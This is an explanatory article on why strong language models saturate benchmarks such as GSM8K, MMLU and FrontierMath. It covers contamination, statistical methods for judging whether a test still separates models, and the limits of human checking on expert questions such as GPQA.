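# Why strong language models saturate easy benchmarks, and how to build tasks that stay hard for them and checkable by people

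## Why easy tests stop showing errors in strong models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers usually publish the scores when they release a new model. Most benchmarks eventually become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer tells them apart. Within a few years or, more recently, a few months, the best models make almost no mistakes on questions that defeated every model when the benchmark was released. This has happened to tests of school arithmetic and general knowledge, and in 2026 to a set of research-level mathematics problems. Researchers can respond by writing harder tests, but questions that defeat a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date) are often too hard for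 people to mark.

### Two worn-out tests

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems. Each problem is an item, meaning a single question or task in a benchmark. In one item, Mrs. Lim gets 68 gallons of milk from her cows one morning and 82 gallons that evening. The next morning she gets 18 gallons fewer than she did the first morning. She sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The solver has to find how much she earned. She got 50 gallons the second morning, for a total of 200, so she sold 176 gallons and earned $616.

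That 616 is in the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the GSM8K problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem entered the set only if the two answers matched. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems still had serious faults. The grader is whatever decides if a response passes. For GSM8K, it is usually a small program that compares the last number in the response with the key. It doesn't check the working, so a response that reaches 616 through bad reasoning passes.

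The other test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, many of them from practice exams. An easy one asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is B, 76, because subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75 but leaves out one end of the list. The grader needs only the letter to mark the answer.

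Both tests were hard when they appeared. In October 2021, OpenAI reported that a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a sample of GSM8K problems, while its best system scored 55% on the same problems. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend for ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on example solutions, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%. That is about 57,000 times as many as the largest version of GPT-3, the model they started from. They were right to call this extrapolation naive, since the top reported scores were above 95% by June 2024.

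In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and UnifiedQA, a smaller specialised model, scored 48.9%. Random guessing gives 25%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess, and thought the test would likely remain "an enduring and informative goalpost". In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* still listed MMLU scores, with 90.2% for GPT-4.1, 90.8% for GPT-4.5 and 91.8% for the reasoning model o1, all above the expert estimate. By August 2026, the developers of frontier models had stopped reporting them. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no MMLU score for any of the four frontier models they surveyed. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, tracked 52 benchmarks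 through the releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that developers tended to report a test less often, or drop it, once their models scored high.

### Why a score rises

A model's score can rise because the model got better at the skill. It can also rise because of contamination, which means that the training data included the test items or close copies of them. Or the developers may have tuned the model towards the test by training it on similar questions or on the answer format, without using the test items themselves.

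Several of these causes can affect the same score. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4's training data included problems from the GSM8K training set. OpenAI checked that the test problems were absent, and advised readers to place the score somewhere between real transfer to a new task and full tuning for the benchmark. Contamination also doesn't require a word-for-word copy of the test. For *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers reworded all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, kept the numbers and answers, and trained models on the result, so the models were trained on every test problem without its original wording.

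Nobody can tell from a score alone how much of it comes from skill and how much from contamination, and Deveci and Ataman consider the balance "generally unknown" for most saturated tests. The difference matters because people use test scores to predict how a model will do on questions outside the test, and only skill supports that prediction.

### Writing the test again

The most direct way to separate skill from contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model scores as well on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They spent about $180,000. They hired annotators (people who write, review or label items) and barred them from using language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that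 many steps. A second person solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This check left 1,419 of 2,108 drafts, and a further audit left 1,375. The team then removed more problems to match the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 in the final set, GSM1k.

Models could score lower on the new test simply because it is harder, so the team compared the difficulty of the two tests. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, each scored about the same on both tests, although GPT-2's result is weak evidence because it solves under 1% of the problems on either.

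The table gives some of the results, in per cent correct, from the spring and summer of 2024.

| Model | GSM8K (public) | GSM1k (fresh) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |

The first four models lose six to eight points, far more than chance would explain. The last three show no meaningful loss, because a difference of two points is noise on tests of this size. Several families of smaller models, especially Phi and Mistral, did worse on the fresh problems at almost every size, while every frontier model of the time scored about the same. Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, still solved half of a set of problems it cannot have seen.

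Was memory the reason for the gaps? Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, using

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the i-th token (a word or a piece of one), $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. Models tend to assign higher values to text they have trained on. Across models the measure rose with the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract prints the same figure as a squared correlation. On either reading most of the variation is left unexplained.) The exceptions are instructive. Math-Shepherd, with one of the largest gaps, assigned the test text a rather low probability; the team suspected that the model had picked up GSM8K's chains of reasoning indirectly, from the synthetic data behind its training. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K items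 in their training data and showed almost no gap. So a gap can arise without direct contamination, and a little contamination need not produce one.

The result for frontier models has two possible explanations. Either their developers kept the test out of the training data, or the models had seen it but were good enough that this made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data of its largest model alone. GSM1k cannot settle which explanation is right, but it does show that the high scores did not depend on having seen the items. It is also poor at detecting tuning towards the format, because it copies GSM8K's format, so whatever a model gains from practice on that kind of question carries over.

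*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that changing the numbers in GSM8K questions can lower scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) deliberately contaminated small models with MATH, a harder mathematics test. It found that the memorised performance was brittle and depended on how much randomness was allowed in the output and how long the solutions were. Further training on fresh data diluted it. The largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to frontier models.

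*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a way to check whether base models, which are models before the training that turns them into assistants, have seen a test in training. The researchers gave a model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. A model that has not seen the test produces more text in the same style. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the test, with their answers, and over many runs it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The lower score is a lower bound on the model's skill rather than an estimate of it, because the model could surely have solved some of the reproduced problems unaided.

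The same researchers repeated a test on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had slightly altered. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. They take the drops as a sign that the models were tuned towards the original tasks. That inference holds only if the altered tasks are no harder than the originals, a condition GSM1k's makers worked hard to meet in their own test. These results don't overturn the 2024 finding about closed frontier models, which outsiders cannot probe in the same way, but they do mean that a clean result for one generation of models doesn't guarantee one for the next.

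### How fast tests wear out now

Scores on GSM8K rose from 55% to above 95% in a little under three years. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose by a larger amount in about eight months.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the benchmark's 48 problems (31%) in January 2026. The previous best was 19%. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI had kept the other 20 private. The model solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Contamination would have helped it do better on the 28 than on the 20, so Epoch AI saw no sign of it, though the two groups are small and may not be equally hard.

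By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between, so the January and June scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections do not account for a rise of that size. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% at the start of the year. In September, OpenAI declared the test saturated in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, which reported a score of 97.6% for that model.

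### What goes missing with the errors

A test that everyone passes cannot rank those who take it. A model that scores 95% on GSM8K misses about 66 of the 1,319 test items. If nearly 2% of the items are faulty, as many as 26 of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key, which would leave only a few dozen for comparing leading models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) makes the general point that scores cannot separate top models once measurement uncertainty exceeds the true gap between them. A saturated score can also hide large differences in ability. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, matches GPT-4.5 on MMLU at 90.6%, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, Agarwal and Jain list it at 11.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 64.7%.

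Researchers who build tools to catch language models' mistakes, or who study whether people can catch them, need a supply of mistakes, and easy tests stop providing them as models improve. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to recognise good solutions. They sampled 100 attempts at each problem and labelled each attempt right or wrong. If the generator had always been right, they would have had no wrong attempts to train the verifier on. Researchers can ask a model to make mistakes on purpose, and several datasets contain such errors. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) reject this substitute in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, arguing that invented errors cannot show how a detector performs in realistic settings.

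Saturation can also show that a model has learned what a test measures. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in GSM8K. A model that scores above 90% on it, and just as well on fresh problems, has largely learned school arithmetic. The test remains useful as a minimum standard for new or smaller models. FrontierMath looks like a similar case. Alongside the 97.6% score, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. Such a result is evidence of skill that no benchmark score can provide, because an open problem has no answer key that could have leaked into the training data.

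### Hard for the model, checkable by a person

A test item meant to collect errors from a frontier model must therefore make the model fail and allow a person to show that it failed. Kamoi and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to collect natural mistakes. School mathematics was too easy to produce any. Questions that require expert knowledge and tasks built on very long texts would have produced many, but neither the annotators nor later users of the data could have analysed the responses reliably.

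Answers to expert questions are hard to check because the checker needs specialist knowledge. Epoch AI reports comments from some of the mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems on solutions found by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One judged a solution broadly sound but its written explanation not rigorous enough. Another found that two correct answers relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Few people besides the problem writers could have made these judgments. Checking answers about a book-length text can take a lot of labour, because confirming that something never happens in the book requires reading all of it.

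Kamoi and colleagues tried to build tasks that were hard for models but that people could still check. They kept the inputs to a few hundred words and required only high-school mathematics and facts found in Wikipedia. They made the tasks difficult by asking models to write a maths problem that met several requirements at once, compare a claim with its evidence piece by piece, or answer a question that contained one small factual error. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses. To label 900 responses from GPT-4 and the open model Llama 2 70B, 14 annotators needed 90 hours, or six minutes per response. Both models are now more than three years old.

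## How to tell whether a test still separates models

Writing new tasks and labelling the responses takes a lot of work, so a researcher should first check whether an existing test still separates the best models. This means comparing the gap between their scores with the gap that chance could produce. A gap between 97% and 93% is far too large to be luck on a test of 10,000 items, but one between 60% and 57% could easily be luck on a test of 100, so the top score alone isn't enough to tell.

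### The gap between first and fifth place

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how large that variation typically is. For a test of $n$ items marked right or wrong, a model with score $s$ (as a fraction) has a standard error of

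$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

To check a test, take the five best scores and subtract the fifth, $s_5$, from the first, $s_1$. The standard error of that gap is

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n}}$$

If the gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold, the test cannot reliably tell the first model from the fifth.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, no longer separated the top coding models by early 2026. Amin (2026) compiled published scores up to March of that year in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* and found the top five coding models within 1.3 points of each other, at around 80%. The standard error of the difference between two scores at that level is about 2.5 points, so the five were statistically tied. The same five models were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,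 so they still differed a good deal in ability.

The threshold of 1.96 is slightly too lenient here, because the researcher picks the first- and fifth-place models after seeing the scores. Even if all five models are equally good, the highest and lowest scores will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors over a quarter of the time by chance. A threshold of about 2.7 lowers that rate to 5%.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. MGSM has 250 arithmetic problems, each in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language tends to fail it in the others. When Miller accounted for such groups, the standard error on MGSM was 1.9 times as large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large.

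### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* condenses this comparison into a saturation index. It divides the gap by its standard error and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2)$$

An exact tie gives an index of 1. The paper sorts the values into five categories: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. Unusually, its standard error replaces the number of items $n$ with an "effective" number $n^\alpha$. By default $\alpha = 0.5$, so the effective number is the square root of $n$.

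The same scores can give a high or low saturation index, depending on whether we divide by the number of test items or its square root when calculating the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 92% on a test of 1,319 items, the size of the GSM8K test set. The two products $s(1-s)$ are 0.0564 and 0.0736, which add up to 0.13. If we divide by the square root of 1,319, about 36.3, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.13/36.3}$, or about 6 points. The two-point gap is then a third of a standard error, and the index is 0.89, at the top of the "high" category. If we divide by the full 1,319, the standard error is about 1 point, the gap is 2.01 standard errors, and the index is 0.02, which counts as "low".

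The researchers chose the square root of the item count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full count would have given the largest ones tiny standard errors and very low indices. But a very large test can detect very small gaps, whether or not they matter. A better reason to use a larger standard error is that the simple formula leaves out some sources of noise, such as grouped items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for that would multiply them by 1.7 to 2.5. The square root overcorrects, multiplying them by six on a test of 1,319 items and by more on larger tests.

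The paper's own sensitivity check shows the same problem. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when the full count replaced the square root, and 48.3% did when the third-best model replaced the fifth. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking tests by saturation but poor for deciding whether a particular test is saturated.

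The paper examines five benchmarks, using leaderboard scores from around the end of 2025. The last two columns of this table show the results of repeating its calculation with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index as published | Gap in standard errors, full count | Index, full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
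| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.001 |

When the standard error is calculated from the full number of items, only the last three of the five tests separate the first model from the fifth. When it is calculated from the square root of that number, none of the five gaps reaches 1.96 standard errors. Even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.2 standard errors, although the paper describes that test as strongly discriminating. The paper's categories don't match the significance test on the full count either, since Math-500 gets a "low" index there for a gap of five questions that could well be chance. To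 judge one test, a researcher should report the gap and its standard error from the real number of items, and not use the categories.

### Tied at the top or tied in the middle

Leading models can also tie well below the maximum score. The researchers call this stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for ties near the highest score the test allows. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its best models scored only about 79%. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. The slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a test on which models' scores clustered for a time and then spread out.

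The index alone cannot distinguish the two states, so anyone using it also has to check the top score. Its formula contains only the gap and the standard error, and the researchers use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition.

A low plateau may also be permanent. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different kinds of task. The mathematics tests with high indices all had nearly perfect top scores. All but one of the writing tests also had high indices, but most of the writing tests had top scores well below the maximum. According to Majumdar, the best response to a writing task depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't contain, so no model can score perfectly, however capable. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also fit noisy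 grading or writing weaknesses that all the models share.

The difference between saturation and stagnation matters to someone collecting errors. A test on which the leading models are stuck at 79% is useless for ranking them, but each model still fails about a fifth of the items. If people can confirm those failures, the test remains a good source of mistakes.

### What happened to sixty benchmarks

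*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calculates the index for 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025. It also records 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and who wrote the items. Twenty-nine of the 60 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. That count depends on the index using the square root of the number of items. Using the full number would lower every index, so it could only reduce the count.

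In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The age effect is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend is not statistically significant on its own. The size effect is partly built into the measure. The standard error shrinks as the number of items $n$ grows, so two tests with the same top scores will get different indices if one has more items. Larger tests do have finer resolution, but the regression isn't independent evidence of that.

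Several safeguards that benchmark designers rely on made no clear difference to saturation. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as tests with fixed options. That comparison is fairly solid, with 31 benchmarks against 28 and similar ages in both groups. The comparison between private and public tests is much weaker, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private tests that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The researchers reject the idea that public tests saturate faster, and their slides list private test sets among the things that do "not prevent saturation". Four benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion and show only that some private tests become saturated too.

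Expert-written benchmarks looked more durable than crowdsourced ones, and a few, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, so it's hard to tell whether the difference came from who wrote them or from their age. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only tests, but they were also 16 months younger on average, so the same problem applies.

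All of these results rely on public leaderboards, which mix different test conditions and often omit new models. When developers stop reporting scores on an old test, its top five becomes a list of old models. Agarwal and Jain add that a developer may leave out a score because of cost or marketing, so a missing score is not proof of saturation. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, avoids outdated lists by measuring the spread among the top ten scorers released in the previous 12 months and giving no weight to a test with fewer than three such models. This measure is easy to keep up to date, but it ignores the number of test items, so a small test can seem to separate models when the spread is mostly noise.

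### Why headroom matters

Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest score a test allows. That maximum may be below 100% if the answer key has errors. As headroom shrinks, the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in score, and the number of items needed to detect it grows quickly.

One way to hold the difference in ability constant is to measure it in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Take two models 0.4 apart on this scale. If the weaker one scores 50%, the stronger scores 59.9%, and a test needs about 190 items for that gap to equal 1.96 standard errors. If the weaker one scores 95%, the stronger scores 96.6%, and the test needs about 1,200 items. At 99% and 99.3% it needs about 5,900. The approximate rule, with $\delta$ for the difference in log-odds and $p$ for the average of the two scores, is

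$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 1.96^2}{\delta^2\, p(1-p)}$$

The product $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that pass, is largest at 50% and falls towards zero at either end, so a test that nearly every model fails separates them as poorly as one that nearly every model passes.

Even these figures are optimistic, because when the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. To detect the difference four times out of five, a researcher needs roughly twice as many items, about 400 at 50% and 2,500 at 95%. In a similar example with a three-point gap, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. Task sets that people must check by hand will rarely be that large. Fewer items are enough only if the models score near the middle of the range or the researcher makes better use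 of each item.

### Comparing models on the same items

Two models usually answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The formulas so far ignore this and treat the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired comparison accounts for it by using the difference between the models' scores on each question.

In the earlier example, a model with 94% on 1,319 items gets about 26 more right than a model with 92%. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to this lead. If their errors were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 172 items, and the standard error of the difference would be about 13 items, the square root of 172. The lead would then be two standard errors, as before. If they instead disagree on only 86 items, and the better model is right on 56 of those and the other on 30, the lead is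 still 26, but the standard error falls to about 9, so the lead is 2.8 standard errors.

Disagreement on about 86 items is realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, about half the variance of an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison therefore needs about half as many items to detect the same gap.

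Wang also distinguishes two kinds of noise. One comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions will reduce it. The other comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the second kind, which was usually the larger in Wang's paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, two typical models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison can separate them. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

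These methods require each model's result on each item. A leaderboard that publishes one score per model doesn't provide that, and the saturation index can't use pairing because it is calculated only from published scores.

### Item response theory

Item-level results also show which questions still do some work. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

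$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. Researchers estimate these values by fitting them to many models' right and wrong answers.

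*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses the fitted values to choose questions. A question provides $a^2P(1-P)$ of information about a model, where $a$ is the question's discrimination and $P$ is the model's chance of solving it. The product $P(1-P)$ also determines headroom. At equal discrimination, a question the model has a 95% chance of solving provides about a fifth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of solving. The method estimates the model's ability, asks the most informative remaining question, updates the estimate and repeats. The researchers fitted it on 102 models and tested it on six others at many points during training. On 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, one model's accuracy levelled off for the last 30% of its training, while its estimated ability kept rising. The test still contained questions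 hard enough to register the improvement, but it didn't show in the average because that also included the easy questions.

Questions also differ in discrimination, which is how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. A test with many questions may therefore have far fewer that help separate any given pair of models.

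The method has two limitations when applied to frontier models. First, tests for people are often calibrated on thousands of test-takers, whereas language model data cover tens or hundreds of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can make the item estimates much less precise. Second, the method assigns the same maximum difficulty to all items that none of the fitted models solved. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than all the fitted ones will quickly be left with only those items. The estimates therefore need refitting whenever stronger models appear.

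Findings about which tests best separate models go out of date. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) applied item response theory to 29 datasets and 18 models, and listed HellaSwag among the three best datasets for distinguishing the strongest models of the time. By mid-2026, Hudson reported that leading models were close to a ceiling of about 95% on it.

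A cruder check, which needs no fitting, is to set aside every item that all the leading models solve and count the rest. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) splits tests this way and then tests whether the solved items can still separate models. The researchers gave a language model pairs of correct solutions by different models and had it judge which showed more ability. They used these judgments to predict how each model would do on the harder items. The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones. But the method was unreliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method may help rank models on a saturated test, but it doesn't produce wrong answers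 to study.

### One scale for many tests

A single test covers only a limited range of ability, so following models over several years means joining tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the same equation, applied to whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ its slope. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared through other models that have taken both tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the approach with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

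The slope shows how long a test is likely to stay useful. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test, ARC-AGI, separates models better near its difficulty but saturates sooner. By the formula, models with ECI scores of 165 and 170 would score 83% and 88% on WeirdML, but 98.4% and 99.4% on ARC-AGI.

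Placing models on a single scale means assuming that one number can describe each of them. Ho and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and show where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. They also think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models score near zero on them and the data barely constrain the estimate. Epoch AI adds that developers can tune their models towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the index.

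Combining tests into one index doesn't restore their lost ability to separate models. Epoch AI includes a model in its Epoch Capabilities Index only if at least four of the model's adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on all but three of its tests would be left out.

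## How far people can check answers to expert questions

Few people can confirm a model's mistakes on graduate-level science questions. An annotator without the necessary expertise must learn enough to judge the response, trust the answer key, or go by how convincing the response sounds. Experiments since 2023 show that half an hour of web searching often isn't enough, and that people in a hurry accept many wrong answers.

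### How to measure a checker

The most direct way to measure a checker's accuracy is to give them responses whose correctness the researcher already knows and count the mistakes. A checker can accept a wrong response or reject a right one. The share of wrong responses that the checker accepts is the false positive rate. For anyone collecting errors from a strong model, rejecting right responses soon becomes the bigger problem.

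Suppose a model gets a fraction $e$ of the questions wrong, and a checker judges any response correctly with probability $a$. Among the responses that the checker rejects, the share that are real errors is

$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

If a checker is right 80% of the time and a model fails half the questions, 80% of the responses the checker rejects are real errors. If the model fails only 5% of the questions, that share falls to 17%, and the rest of the rejected responses are correct answers that the checker misjudged. A checker who is right 98% of the time would raise the share to 72%. Annotators who could reliably find errors in 2023 models may therefore not be accurate enough to do so in 2026 models.

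When nobody knows the right answers, researchers measure how often checkers agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who each accept 90% of responses at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for the two random checkers and 1 for perfect agreement. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two people can share a misconception.

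The remaining limits are time and money, but paying more people doesn't guarantee usable labels, even when the task needs no special knowledge. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) hired 124 native English speakers to mark unsupported statements in one-line hotel summaries. Each person saw eight real examples and two attention checks, which can catch carelessness but can't show whether a careful person knows enough to judge. One check praised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Only 24% passed the checks, despite three pilot studies, a bonus for passing and a total cost of almost £800. Specialists reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that annotators marked whatever they could not find quickly.

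### GPQA and the limits of looking things up

Rein and colleagues (2023) used GPQA, a "Google-proof" set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to measure that second problem. An expert in the field wrote each question and explained the answer. A second expert tried to answer it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three skilled non-experts, who had or were working towards a PhD in a different field, then tried it. For example, a chemist might attempt a question on quantum mechanics.

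According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts got only 34% of the questions right, where guessing would give 25%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. The experts got 65%, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes they later recognised. Three non-experts attempted each question, and their work alone took over 670 hours.

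The makers wanted questions that outsiders could not answer because they were studying scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems that have more expertise than they do. In such an experiment, the non-expert acts as the supervisor, a model supplies answers or arguments, and researchers use the experts' answers to check whether the supervisor reached the right conclusion. A supervisor who could find the answer with a web search would not need the help that the experiment is meant to test.

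The same property makes GPQA hard to use when annotators need to study a model's mistakes. An annotator can check the letter a model chose against the answer key in seconds, but can't tell where the reasoning went wrong or whether the key is wrong. Expert-written question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, generally have this problem.

Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Agreement between two experts is good evidence that the answer key is right. But because the questions were chosen this way, those experts automatically score 100% on the subset, so their scores can't serve as a human comparison.

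### The errors left on GPQA Diamond

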